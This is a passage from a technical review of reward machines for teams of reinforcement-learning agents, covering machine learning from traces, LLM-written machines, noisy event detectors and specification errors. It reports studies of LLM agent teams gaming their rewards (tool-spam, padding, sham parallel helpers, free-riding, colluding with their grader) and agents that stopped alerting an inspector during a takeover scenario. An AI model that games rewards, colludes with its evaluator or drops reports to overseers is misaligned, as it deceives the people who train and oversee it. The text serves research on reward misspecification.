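Learning the parts separately avoids this difficulty, but somebody has to define the parts first. Ardon and colleagues assume that the division into sub-tasks is known, and that each agent has a labelling function and receives a signal when its sub-task is complete. They hope that the learned machines together express the team's goal, but do not prove it.

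The completion signal also determines what the machine will reward. Suppose the signal for agent 2 has a bug and reports success as soon as agent 2 steps onto the red button, before agent 3 arrives. The program then stores Y, G, 2on as a goal trace. A correct machine would still require R at that point, so ILASP would reject it for failing to fit the trace. The machine it accepts gives a reward of 1 for stepping onto the button alone. More episodes don't help, because the signal mislabels them in the same way.

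A learner that infers a machine from observed rewards generally has no other information about what the designer wanted. The learned machine may still make a mistake in the rewards easier to find, since a person can read it and notice, for example, that it finishes too early. But it can reveal only mistakes that occurred in the recorded episodes. If a mistake depends on something that no event describes, no ordinary machine can reproduce it, a problem Corazza and colleagues met with noisy rewards.

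### Translating descriptions and images

In *RM-VLM* (November 2026), Parac, Ardon and colleagues used a language model to write reward machines for single agents and a vision-language model to detect the events in images. Google's Gemma-4-31B served as both models. The designer supplies each task as a sentence, such as "open both the drawer and the window", along with a description of the scene and its physical constraints. The language model first lists the events needed for the tasks and then writes the machines. The vision-language model checks whether a given event or condition holds in each image.

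An earlier system, *ARM-FM* (2025), also had foundation models write reward machines. According to Parac and colleagues, it used the environment's source code to program the event detector, and no such code is available when the environment is a real kitchen viewed through a camera.

Parac and colleagues compared the generated machines with expert-written ones on twelve tasks, with ten attempts at each. They counted a generated machine as correct if it accepted the same event sequences as the expert-written one, up to length 15.

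| What the language model had to do | Correct machines |
|---|---|
| Write a machine for each independent sub-goal, using the experts' events | 120 of 120 |
| Write a machine for each independent sub-goal, using its own events | 114 of 120 |
| Write one machine for the whole task, using the experts' events | 87 of 120 |

The six failures with the model's own events were malformed machines, for example with two possible next states for the same event. A program can detect such faults and prompt the model again. A well-formed machine for the wrong task would be harder to catch. None occurred in this test, but the task descriptions were short and fairly unambiguous.

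Most of the failures with a single machine came from three robot tasks that can be completed in several orders. The language model failed all 30 attempts at these tasks. If a drawer and a window can each be locked, unlocked or open, two separate machines need three states each, while one machine has to cover nine combinations. But the number of orders does not fully explain the failures, because the model wrote a correct single machine in all ten attempts at the grid version of the task with red, blue and green objects, which also allows several orders.

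Detecting events was harder than writing machines. On a simple coloured grid, the vision-language model labelled 99.6% of cases correctly. In the robot scenes, its accuracy depended on the question:

| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Is the cube in the drawer? | 99.3% |
| Is the drawer unlocked? | 98.3% |
| Is the window unlocked? | 97.0% |
| Is the drawer open? | 74.6% |
| Is the window fully open? | 59.0% |

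The window was fully open in 36.1% of the images, so always answering "no" would have scored 63.9%.

To limit the damage from wrong labels, the agent keeps a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one. This way, the agents did about as well as with perfect labels on eleven of the twelve tasks. On the twelfth, closing and locking both the drawer and the window, the success rate was 0.53, compared with 0.97 with perfect labels. A different learning algorithm raised that rate to 0.92 with the same faulty labels, so the detector was not the only cause.

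The agents in these experiments trained on the expert-written machines rather than the generated ones. Parac and colleagues therefore tested machine generation and event detection separately, and did not measure how often the whole process, from a sentence to a trained agent, succeeds. The designer still has to label some recorded episodes by hand, because the safeguard depends on knowing how often the detector is wrong.

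### Language models and teams

No published system appears to turn a description into a reward machine for a team. The closest work on teams uses language models without automata. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) has a language model compare pairs of states from each agent's point of view, and uses the rankings to train a separate reward for each agent. Separate rankings help with credit assignment because they can credit an agent for doing something useful without also crediting a teammate who makes a mistake at the same time. A single ranking for the whole team would be ambiguous in that case.

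*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), a position paper, argues that designers should describe in ordinary language how they want a team to behave and let a language model write the reward code. In one of its examples, the objective is for robots to work together efficiently without collisions. A reward machine could include a collision as an event, but someone would still have to decide which events count as working efficiently.

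Parac and colleagues already prompt the language model to write separate machines, which a program then combines by parallel composition, as Neary and colleagues do. But the model divides the task by sub-goal, not by agent. For a team, it would also have to propose which events each agent observes, which depends on where the agents are and what they can detect. A program could then run the bisimilarity test on each proposed split and reject those that fail.

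## Which specification errors does a reward machine prevent in a team?

A designer who writes rewards for a team can make two kinds of mistake. The team reward may not match what the designer wants, so a team with the highest possible score still does the wrong thing. Or the team reward may be right, but the agents learn from individual rewards that don't add up to it, so each agent scores well on its own reward while the team fails.

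Suppose two robots have to meet in a hall and then go to their own rooms. A team reward of 1 whenever both robots are in their rooms is wrong, because robots that skip the meeting earn it too. Even if the team reward requires the meeting, the robots' individual rewards can be wrong. If each robot learns from a reward for reaching its own room quickly, neither has any reason to wait in the hall for the other.

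Even a careful designer can get the team reward wrong. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) models a designer who chooses a reward by predicting how the robot will behave under it. The prediction depends on the designer's beliefs about the task and the robot's abilities. If those beliefs are false, the reward can produce different behavior in the real environment than the designer expected. The paper proves that in some cases every reward the designer would accept has this problem.

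*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) describes how faulty individual rewards can lead agents to hoard resources or put their own sub-tasks first to earn local bonuses. In Overcooked, this results in blocked corridors and badly timed cooperation.

### Steps in the wrong order

By definition, a task-completion machine gives no reward until the team has done the steps in the right order, so this benefit doesn't need experimental evidence. The benefit matters in the corridor task, where no Markovian reward works.

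How much a reward machine helps depends on the environment. In the buttons task, the coloured regions already enforce the order of the steps. If the episode ends at the goal, a Markovian reward of 1 for entering the goal cell would be earned in exactly the same episodes as the eight-state machine's reward. The agents would still need some memory to act well, but the reward would be correct.

In the rendezvous task, by contrast, the agents can go straight to their goals without meeting. A team that did this would still receive a Markovian reward for having everyone at their goals, but would receive no reward from the team machine.

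A machine that states the order also gives some protection when the designer is wrong about the environment. Suppose the wall in the buttons task has a gap the designer overlooked. Under the Markovian reward, agent 1 can walk through the gap and earn the team 1 without anyone pressing a button. The team machine has no transition for Goal from its initial state, so the shortcut earns 0. But if the designer only wanted the team to reach the goal, the shortcut was a good solution.

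### A bonus the agent can collect again

Because a reward for completing the task arrives late, designers often add bonuses for progress. Suppose the designer of the buttons task adds a bonus of 0.1 each time agent 2 steps onto the red button. The discount factor is 0.9, as in Neary and colleagues' experiments.

Agent 2 could step on and off the button for ever and collect the bonus every second step. Counting from the first bonus, this is worth

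0.1 × (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.53.

Or it could step on once and stay there, so that the team finishes ten steps later:

0.1 + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.1 + 0.35 = 0.45.

The best policy under this reward never completes the task. Looping yields a higher return than finishing whenever the team still needs nine or more steps. The bonus is harmless only below about 0.082 with ten steps to go, and only below about 0.028 with twenty. To choose a safe bonus, the designer therefore needs to know how long the rest of the task will take.

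Writing the same bonus into a reward machine does not help. If the designer puts an output of 0.1 on agent 2's two arrival transitions in the team machine (u₂ to u₃ and u₄ to u₅), agent 2 can collect the bonus repeatedly by moving the machine back and forth between u₂ and u₃. The two values are again 0.53 and 0.45. When agent 2 steps off, the machine returns to the state it was in before the first bonus, so it has no record that the agent has already received one.

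The simplest fix is to give reward only for completing the task, as Neary and colleagues do. The loop is then worth 0 and finishing is worth 0.35.

A designer who wants to keep the bonus can give it only once. The machine then needs a second copy of u₂ and of u₄ for the case where agent 2 has already stepped on the button, which increases the number of states from eight to ten. Arrivals from the copies receive no reward.

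Potential-based shaping also works. Let the potential be 0.1 while agent 2 is on the button and 0 otherwise, including at the end of the episode. By the shaping formula given earlier, agent 2 earns 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for stepping on and loses 0.1 for stepping off one step later. A round trip is worth

0.09 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0,

so repeating it for ever is also worth exactly 0. If agent 2 stays on the button, it loses 0.01 per step while it waits and 0.1 when the task ends. These losses cancel the initial 0.09 and leave only the completion reward.

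| Reward | On and off for ever | On once, finish ten steps later |
|---|---|---|
| Completion, plus 0.1 for every arrival on the button | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| The same bonus on the machine's arrival transitions | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Completion only | 0 | 0.35 |
| Completion, plus 0.1 for the first arrival only | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Completion, plus shaping with potential 0.1 | 0 | 0.35 |

These results follow from arithmetic, and the automaton is only partly responsible for them. Shaping works just as well with ordinary rewards. The machine adds a way to record that a bonus has been given and a graph that a program can search for possible loops of this kind. Any cycle with a positive output and no negative one is a candidate, although the environment may rule some out. Toro Icarte and colleagues also propose automated reward shaping, which derives the potentials from the machine's structure so that the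 designer doesn't have to invent them.

Whether agent 2 learns the loop also depends on the training method. In solo training, the simulated teammates respond so quickly that waiting on the button is worth about 0.73 to agent 2 on average, or 0.83 with the bonus. That is more than 0.53, so agent 2 would learn to wait despite the faulty bonus. A team that trained together, with longer waits, could learn the loop.

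### Separate successes that amount to the team's

The protection against faulty individual rewards comes from the theorem on valid decompositions, which guarantees that, under its assumptions, the team succeeds exactly when every agent does. A designer who sets individual bonuses by hand has no comparable check.

However, the theorem is about complete success, and the sum of the individual rewards can still rank plans differently from the team reward. For example, a three-agent task might have two possible plans. Under the first, agents 2 and 3 always finish their parts, but agent 1 never does. Under the second, all three finish with probability 0.6, and otherwise none does.

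| | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sub-task reward of agent 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Expected sub-task reward of agents 2 and 3, each | 1 | 0.6 |
| Sum of the sub-task rewards | 2 | 1.8 |
| Expected team reward | 0 | 0.6 |

Both plans are consistent with the theorem, but two of the three agents do better under the plan that always fails. A valid split ensures that the agents' rewards match the team's on what counts as success, but not on which risks are worth taking.

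Neary and colleagues trained teams only on valid splits. Those teams succeeded, but without a team trained on an invalid split for comparison, the results do not show how much harm the validity test prevents.

### Failure with no way out

A designer can also make failure permanent, as u₈ did in the draft version of the buttons task. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* includes a rejecting state for this purpose in its definition of a reward machine.

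A Markovian penalty is weaker than a rejecting state. A team that breaks something and then completes the task receives the completion reward minus the penalty, so if the penalty is too small, the team is still better off making the mistake. With a rejecting state, a team that makes the mistake loses all the reward it could still have earned, and the designer does not have to guess how large a penalty to set.

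With discounting, though, that remaining reward may be small. Suppose a team can finish safely in twenty steps, or take a shortcut that finishes in ten but leads to the rejecting state with probability p. With γ = 0.9, the safe route is worth 0.12 and the shortcut (1 − p) × 0.35. An optimal team would therefore take the shortcut for any p below 0.65, accepting even a 60% chance of ruining the task to save ten steps. With γ = 0.99, it would accept a risk of up to about 10%. The designer can discourage this with a negative output on the transition into the rejecting state, but still has to choose the size of that penalty.

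*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* argues more generally that discounting makes ordinary reward machines miss some intuitive specifications and cause behaviour nobody wanted.

In a team, the failure state also has to survive the split, which it did not in the generator task.

### Reward programs written by language models

Urgun and Gungor deal with faulty individual rewards by trial instead of proof. They keep the team reward as it is and have a language model write short programs that calculate a bonus for each agent at each step. Each agent learns from the team reward plus its own bonus. The search runs as follows:

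1. The language model writes four candidate programs.
2. A checker rejects programs that crash, behave randomly or produce bonuses outside a fixed range.
3. A new team trains from scratch with each remaining program.
4. The search keeps the program whose team earns the most team reward, without counting the bonuses.
5. The language model receives the results and writes four more. It also learns how evenly the bonuses were spread, whether they rose and fell together, and how far the agents' actions depended on each other.

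The fourth step guards against harmful bonuses. If a bonus makes agents hoard onions, the team delivers fewer soups and the search discards the program. The search does not test the team reward, because it assumes that reward is correct.

Urgun and Gungor tried this in four Overcooked kitchens, each with two agents. The baseline teams learned from the team reward alone.

| Kitchen | Soups delivered, baseline | Soups delivered, second round | Invalid deliveries, baseline | Invalid deliveries, second round |
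|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 7.40 | 9.40 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| Forced Coordination | 1.60 | 5.15 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Coordination Ring | 0.15 | 7.65 | 11.30 | 0.85 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 11.55 | 19.05 | 6.15 | 1.55 |

The 0.15 is probably a misprint for 0.65, since the team earns 20 points per soup and the reported score is 13. Urgun and Gungor also describe the increase as nearly twelvefold.

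The baseline teams had no bonuses to exploit, so they probably made invalid deliveries because they had not yet learned the task. The fall in invalid deliveries is therefore unlikely to measure misspecification. The experiment is good evidence that well-chosen bonuses help, but it provides little evidence about how often badly chosen ones do harm.

In *GARDEN*, Urgun (2026) asks whether one reward program can serve a whole family of tasks. OpenAI's language model GPT-6.1 Sol develops the program on three scenarios. It can read the simulator's code, study recordings of play and request trial training runs. Urgun then freezes the program and uses it to train new teams on two scenarios hidden from the language model.

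A GARDEN program may keep a limited memory, which it resets at the start of each episode. If that memory can take only finitely many values, the program is close to a reward machine, with the memory as its machine state. But the program reads the raw environment state instead of named events, and nobody has listed its states and transitions, so a designer would have to study the code to find a loop like agent 2's.

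On the two hidden Overcooked kitchens, the frozen program raised the team reward by 58.2% and 52.5% over the benchmark's default reward. The default already includes bonuses for steps such as putting an ingredient in a pot. Urgun kept these bonuses constant, whereas the standard setup phases them out during training, and this may have weakened the baseline.

Urgun also used SMAX, a combat game in which a team of units fights computer-controlled enemies. GARDEN raised the average win rate on the two hidden scenarios from 51.0% to 89.9%. Two simpler searches, in which the language model saw only fixed reports, reached 84.2% and 79.2%. The ranking of the three is uncertain because Urgun ran each search only once, and GARDEN made 155 calls to the language model while the others made 18 each.

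On one hidden scenario, the reward from the weaker of the simpler searches had a 70.8% win rate, compared with 74.6% for the default reward. A reward selected in one setting can therefore do worse than the default in another, and Urgun says that GARDEN does not guarantee transfer either.

One early SMAX draft shows how individual rewards can conflict with the team's. It gave each unit its own survival penalties, but a unit that protects itself by staying out of range does not help the team win. The team won only 22 of 256 battles. After examining the battles and finding missed chances to fire, the language model removed the individual penalties, kept a shared reward for preserving the team and revised several other terms. The next team won 238 of 256. Because several terms changed at once and each draft had only one training run, the individual penalties may explain only part of the difference.

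### One outcome reward for a team of language models

If every agent receives the same reward, individual rewards cannot conflict. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a team of language-model agents this way. One agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model, and they communicate through a message board. The training program adds up the rewards all the agents earn and reinforces everything any of them wrote by the same amount, without trying to estimate each agent's contribution.

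After 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks had risen from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60%, even though a shared reward risks leaving teammates idle. Zarov and colleagues conclude that useful teamwork does not require individual credit. They acknowledge that a shared reward gives a noisy learning signal in long episodes with many agents, and that they did not compare the team with a single agent trained with the same computing power.

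*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 84 works and lists five ways teams of LLM agents exploit their rewards. The last column of the table shows how the definition of a task-completion machine applies to each.

| Failure | What happens | Would paying only on completion prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-parallelism | The lead agent starts helpers that do no useful work, because parallel work earns a bonus | Yes |
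| Free-riding | An agent contributes almost nothing and receives the full shared reward | Not without separate sub-tasks |
| Communication padding | Agents write longer messages because a judge scores each message | Yes |
| Tool-spam | Agents make needless tool calls because each successful call earns a reward | Yes |
| Verifier collusion | The agents and the language model that grades them drift together, until the grades carry no information | No |

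Pseudo-parallelism, padding and tool-spam all resemble agent 2's loop, since the agents can repeat an act that earns a bonus. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi K2.5 model, reports a different remedy. It gave the lead agent one bonus for parallel work and another for helpers that finish, and reduced both to zero during training. This would also work on the red button, where agent 2 would come to prefer finishing once the bonus fell below 0.082. But Zhang warns that as the bonuses fade, the lead agent may stop using helpers. Zarov and colleagues penalise the chief executive for hiring fewer specialists than allowed, which could encourage useless hiring, as a bonus for hiring could.

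Free-riding can come from the training algorithm as well as from the reward. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) traces lazy agents to the way GRPO, a common training algorithm, computes its loss over several turns. It adds a measure of each agent's causal influence to counter this. When the algorithm is the cause, a better statement of the task would not be enough.

Zarov and colleagues also audited their 147 training environments and made 305 fixes. In some environments, an agent could resubmit its work and have it graded again. They fixed this with a latch, a switch that stays set for the rest of the session, and 48 environments adopted the software version that contains it. A latch is in effect a two-state reward machine. They also found faults in the reward design of 11 environments, such as a reward that grew with the number of tool calls. No automaton would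 have prevented the most widespread fault, found in 60 environments, where the feedback revealed some of the reference material used for grading, such as the correct answer.

The outcome reward may also have left out something the designers cared about. Zarov and colleagues placed the agents in simulated situations where they could alert a human to a danger. In a scenario about taking control from a human committee, every run at training step 50 included a report to an independent inspector. From step 100, at most 7% of runs included a report to the inspector or an appeal to the committee. In a cyberattack scenario, reports fell from 77% of runs to none, while in a whistleblowing scenario they fell and then largely recovered. The agents almost never took part in the harmful acts. Zarov and colleagues suspect reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but have not tested this.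 The same designers would have left the same gap in a reward machine unless they had thought to include reporting as an event.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare how often designers misspecify a team's task with and without a reward machine. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025), which extends reward machines beyond finite memory, argues that more precise task definitions reduce misspecification. Toro Icarte and colleagues mention that future work could use formal languages to specify rewards correctly.

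The nearest comparison, *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016), is older and does not involve reward machines. It tested rewards derived from temporal logic formulas against rewards designed by rule of thumb. The logic-based rewards led to better policies in less time in both of its comparisons. Those rewards measured how close the behaviour came to satisfying the formula, so the advantage may have come from more informative feedback as well as from a more accurate statement of the task.

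Experiments on teams with reward machines mostly measure whether agents complete the task the machine describes. Success is judged against the machine itself, so these experiments cannot reveal a mistake in it. A direct test would give designers the same written descriptions of team tasks and ask half of them to write ordinary reward functions and half to write reward machines. Teams of agents would then train on each, and judges who had not seen the rewards would decide whether the resulting behaviour matched the description.

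## Which specification errors does a reward machine leave in place or add?

A reward machine receives only events, so it rewards any run that produces the right events in the right order. If a detector reports an event that has not happened, a team can earn the reward without doing the task. A team can also do the task in a harmful way that no event describes, or follow a machine whose transitions the designer got wrong.

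### A false report stays in the machine

Suppose the detector for the yellow button has a 1% chance of falsely reporting a press at each time step, and its errors are independent. Over 100 steps, the probability of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

One such report can stop a team that has trained with a perfect detector. The machine moves from u_I to u₁, so agent 1 stops heading for the yellow button and waits for the red button to work. Agent 2 walks to the yellow region and finds it closed. No agent now has a reason to press the yellow button, so the team stays stuck until the episode ends.

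A false report changes a Markovian reward for one step only, but a reward machine keeps the mistake in its state. The same memory also gives some protection, because an idle team gets the team machine's reward only after six false reports in the right order. If the detector for Goal also has a 1% error rate, an idle team would get a Markovian reward for that event after 100 steps on average. If all eight events have a 1% error rate, the team would get the machine's reward after roughly 900 steps on average, allowing for false reports that an agent has left the red button. Episodes in the original experiments lasted 1,000 steps, so an idle team would still often earn the reward.

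When an event is rare, even an accurate sensor can often report it falsely. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives the example of an office with a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, both at a coffee machine and away from one. Only 2 of the office's 108 cells contain a coffee machine, so most readings come from cells without one. When the sensor reports coffee, it is right only 65% of the time.

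### Errors that an agent can exploit

Detectors often repeat the same mistake in the same place. Suppose the detector for Goal is right in 99 of 100 cells but wrongly reports the goal in the one cell covered by a doormat. If the mat is 5 steps away and the goal is 20, then with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 is worth 0.59 at the mat and 0.12 at the goal, so an agent that trains on this reward learns to walk to the mat. Further training makes it better at reaching the mat, and an experimenter who measures success by the machine's output will count every such run as a success.

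A detector can mislead an agent even when the training reward is correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, gave single agents the true reward during training but not the true events, so each agent had to estimate the machine state. They compared three ways of doing this:

- Guessing: the program accepts the detector's most likely answer and tracks a single machine state.
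- Step-by-step updating: the program keeps a probability for each machine state and treats every reading as new evidence.
- Prediction from history: a network estimates the machine state from everything the agent has seen.

| Task | Guessing | Step-by-step updating | Prediction from history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig up gold and take it to a depot | Digs up worthless pyrite and leaves | Digs in the same cells again and again | Digs in several different cells |
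| Fetch a package without running a red light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Make sure three kitchen chores are done, then leave | Enters the kitchen and finishes them | Wanders around outside | Enters the kitchen and finishes them |

The car that reverses through the junction has only a forward-facing camera, so it cannot see the light. Because the light is red less than half the time, the program always predicts that the car has broken no rule. The penalty for running a red light arrives only when the car gets home, and the tracked state does not show that it is coming.

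The kitchen robot fails because it counts the same uncertainty many times. Each chore has a one-third chance of being done before the robot arrives. Step-by-step updating applies that chance again at every step the robot spends outside the kitchen, so after t steps the estimated probability that a given chore is done is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps the estimate is 98%, although the robot has no new information.

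Li and colleagues also prove that guessing and step-by-step updating can give wrong probabilities in a partly hidden environment, however good the detector is. Suppose there is an even chance that an event has occurred, and the agent then sees proof that it has not. The probability that the machine has moved to its next state should fall from 0.5 to 0, but the step-by-step rule cannot lower it if the machine has no transition back.

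Over eight runs per task, agents that predicted the machine's state from history did about as well as agents given the true events. Agents with a memory but no reward machine made little progress. However, for most of the tasks the prediction network needed 2,000 training episodes labelled with the true machine states. Li and colleagues warn that the network may do badly where some transitions are too rare to learn from.

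### Learning and running machines with noisy events

The method in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, published in October 2026, needs neither true events nor a finished machine. It does assume that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether the task succeeded. It works as follows:

1. The program converts each sensor reading into a probability that the event occurred.
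2. It samples ten possible event sequences from each recorded episode.
3. ILASP, the logic-based learner described earlier, looks for a machine that minimises its own length plus a penalty for every sequence it fails to explain. Sequences that come up often carry larger penalties, so the learner can ignore a rare one that a sensor error produced.
4. The agent trains with a probability for each machine state as input. If these probabilities fit the known outcomes too poorly, ILASP runs again.

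The experiments covered three office tasks and three tasks with moving coloured balls. The sensors for the first events in each task were noisy, and a reported event was real with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.8. Agents with learned machines took longer but usually ended up performing about as well as agents with correct hand-written ones. The clearest exception was the task of visiting four places in order at the highest noise level. An older learner that treated every report as true did well on the office tasks without noise but much worse with it.

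When reports were right 80% of the time, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, somewhat worse on four and very badly on five. Error-free recordings of a successful episode become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer.

In the coffee task, when all the relevant sensors were noisy, the learned machine did better than the correct one. The correct machine finishes at once if coffee and office occur in the same step, so at every step a little probability moved to the final state. This eventually ended episodes before the agent had done anything. With the learned machine, the probability built up more slowly. A machine that specifies the task correctly may therefore not be the best one when sensors are noisy.

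This method also updates step by step, so it has the kitchen robot's problem. If an agent stands still while the coffee sensor repeats its 65% reading, the probability that it has coffee rises to 88% and then 96%. The agent's reward is the rise in the probability that the task is complete, so an agent at the last stage could earn 0.65 from one false report.

The paper finds that this problem has little practical effect. But its main experiments used sensors that err at random, so there was no particular situation where an agent could exploit the errors. When trained classifiers replaced these sensors, agents with learned machines and agents with hand-written ones both fell clearly short of perfect performance. This may be partly because classifiers repeat their errors in the same situations, though some of the classifiers were also weak.

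In their work on vision-language models as event detectors, Parac and Ardon compared tracking methods in a simple grid with 2% of the event labels flipped. On a task with colour-ordering rules, agents that tracked a single guessed state succeeded 55% of the time, while agents that used the full probability method succeeded 79% of the time. On a task with objects to avoid, the rates were 70% and 85%.

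In a task where a robot opens a drawer and a window, the rates were 59% with guessing, 49% with step-by-step updating and 98% with the full method. Keeping probabilities was therefore not enough by itself. The full method also uses the detector's measured error rates and facts about the scene. For example, the machine ignores a report that the drawer is open if the drawer is still locked.

A better tracking method cannot fix some detector errors. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) shows that when a program observes events incorrectly, there may be no reward machine that reproduces the true reward. For instance, if a detector never registers coffee, "coffee, then office" and "office" look identical, but only the first should earn a reward.

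### When agents disagree about a shared event

These noise experiments all use single agents. In a team, requiring agents to agree on a shared event reduces false reports but increases missed events.

The event R requires agents 2 and 3 to be on the red button. If each falsely reports R with probability 0.01, and their errors are independent, both do so with probability 0.0001. But if each misses a real R 5% of the time, they fail to agree that it occurred in almost 10% of cases, because one miss is enough. With ten agents in the rendezvous task, this rises to about 40%.

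Missed reports cause little delay when the agents can wait and try again. The ten agents would need less than one extra step on average. Missed reports matter more for a momentary event, such as handing over a parcel. If the agents miss it, the machine may never advance to its next state.

The rule also gives no protection when only one agent can check the event. If agent 1 reports Y by mistake, agent 2 agrees, because it cannot tell whether agent 1 is on the yellow button.

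A lost message can be worse, because it leaves the agents' machines at different stages. Suppose agent 3 falsely records R while agent 2 does not. Agent 3's machine outputs 1, so agent 3 can earn nothing more and may leave, with no reason to return. Agent 2 stays on the red button, waiting for agent 3. The theorem that the team succeeds if and only if every agent succeeds no longer applies, because it assumes that the agents synchronise on shared events.

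### Harm that no event describes

Suppose the shortest route to the green button passes through a vase. If the team walks round it, the task takes 20 steps instead of 18. The reward machine has no event for a broken vase, so it gives no penalty for breaking one. With γ = 0.9, the team's discounted return is 0.12 if it walks round the vase and 0.15 if it breaks it, so the best policy under this reward is to break the vase.

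A designer who thinks of the vase can add an event for breaking it. If breakage should be a permanent failure, the machine needs a transition to a failure state from each of its seven non-final states. If breakage should penalize the team once and let it continue, the machine needs a second copy of those seven states to record that the penalty has been applied.

However, the designer has to know about the vase, which is the same difficulty as with the hazardous region in Repairs. A general instruction to avoid unnecessary damage is also hard to turn into a finite list of events.

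Delay raises a similar problem. Discounting gives the team a reason to finish early, but it does not count the time a person waits at a door the robots have blocked. To count that wait, the machine would need one event for the person's arrival and another for the door becoming free.

Events can also be too coarse. The parcel robot described earlier could earn a reward for serving two floors equally because its machine counted each floor's parcels separately. If the only event is "parcel delivered", then ten parcels to one floor and five to each floor produce the same sequence, and adding machine states cannot distinguish them. Similarly, a machine can reward agents for sharing work fairly only if the events identify who did what.

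One response is to check extra requirements outside the reward. Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026) point out in *SPECOLA* that a robot's success rate doesn't show which requirements it violated along the way or whether its success lasted. Their tool monitors such requirements while a policy acts in simulation, and it has adapters for nine simulators and benchmarks. A designer could detect broken objects this way before deployment without changing the reward machine, but someone would still have to think of the requirement and connect it to the right simulator data.

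### How well people write and read formal specifications

Advocates of reward machines often say that people can read them. The closest evidence comes from studies of temporal logic. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied students and researchers who had met linear temporal logic before. Ninety students first helped to generate questions. Three later groups translated formulas into English and English into formulas:

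| Group | Wrong answers when reading formulas | Wrong answers when writing them |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

The questions had already exposed misunderstandings, so these rates probably overstate errors in everyday work. Even so, the researchers got more than a quarter of the writing questions wrong. The most common writing error was leaving out "always", so that a rule meant for the whole run applied only at one moment. Some students also assumed that anything they did not mention would stay unchanged, and a designer who assumed this would see no need to mention the vase.

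In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, to check specifications that someone else had written for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. For each of 30 cases, participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game, some plan that met it could lose, or no plan could meet it.

Participants were right in 45% of cases on average, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three answers. They did better on valid specifications, but when a specification allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right, which is the more dangerous mistake. They were also almost as confident when wrong as when right. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher.

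Siu and colleagues showed the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and found no significant difference between the formats. They also reviewed 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable. None had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

Neither study used automata, so the error rates do not transfer directly to reward machines. Some misunderstandings are less likely with a reward machine. Many participants in the study by Greenman and colleagues thought that "x until y" could hold even if y never happened. A task-completion machine makes the requirement that y happen harder to overlook, because it gives no reward until it reaches a final state.

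Reward machines do allow an error much like leaving out "always", though. A designer who wants breakage to end the task at any stage must add seven transitions, and if the designer forgets one, breakage at that stage won't end the task. The capture-the-flag result probably carries over too, because it was hard to imagine every plan that a specification allows, and the designer of a reward machine has to imagine every event sequence that leads to a final state.

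### Checking a machine before training

A program can help with this because a reward machine is a finite table. Suppose the designer makes one mistake in the buttons machine. When agent 2 leaves the red button, the machine moves from u₅ to u₃, the state for agent 2 alone on the button, instead of to u₄. If agent 2 comes back, the machine stays in u₃ although both agents are on the button.

Running the machine on the usual successful sequence would not reveal this error, because no agent leaves the button in that sequence. The shortest sequences that distinguish the correct machine from the faulty one have eight events. One is Y, G, 2on, 3on, 2off, 2on, R, Goal, for which the correct machine gives 1 and the faulty one gives 0. A tester would have to think of an agent leaving the button and returning.

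Comparing two machines finds where they differ without anyone having to guess which event sequence to test. If two designers each write an eight-state machine for task completion, and the machines ever differ on whether the task is complete, they differ on some sequence of at most 14 events. The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm can find the difference. But if both designers forgot the vase, the comparison would not reveal the omission.

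A designer can also use a model checker to check all paths at once, for example to see whether every route to the final state includes R and whether the team can still finish from every other state. These checks catch violations of the properties the designer writes down. Those properties are often temporal logic formulas, so they can contain the same errors that Greenman and colleagues found. If the designer leaves out "always", the checker may test only the first step and approve a faulty machine.

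A designer may also want to know which parts of a specification a run has met. In *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026) mark each part of a formula as true, false or still open at every step. For a task that requires two keys, the record shows which key the agent collected first. They argue that an automaton's single state leaves out many such details, and present their method as a theoretical basis for future work.

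None of these checks can find a faulty detector, because they assume the events are correct. Testing the detector on random states may also miss the fault, since in the doormat example it would be right in 99% of randomly chosen cells. A better test is to run the trained agent and have a person check each moment at which the detector output Goal. If the agent has learned to use the mat, all of those outputs will be false.
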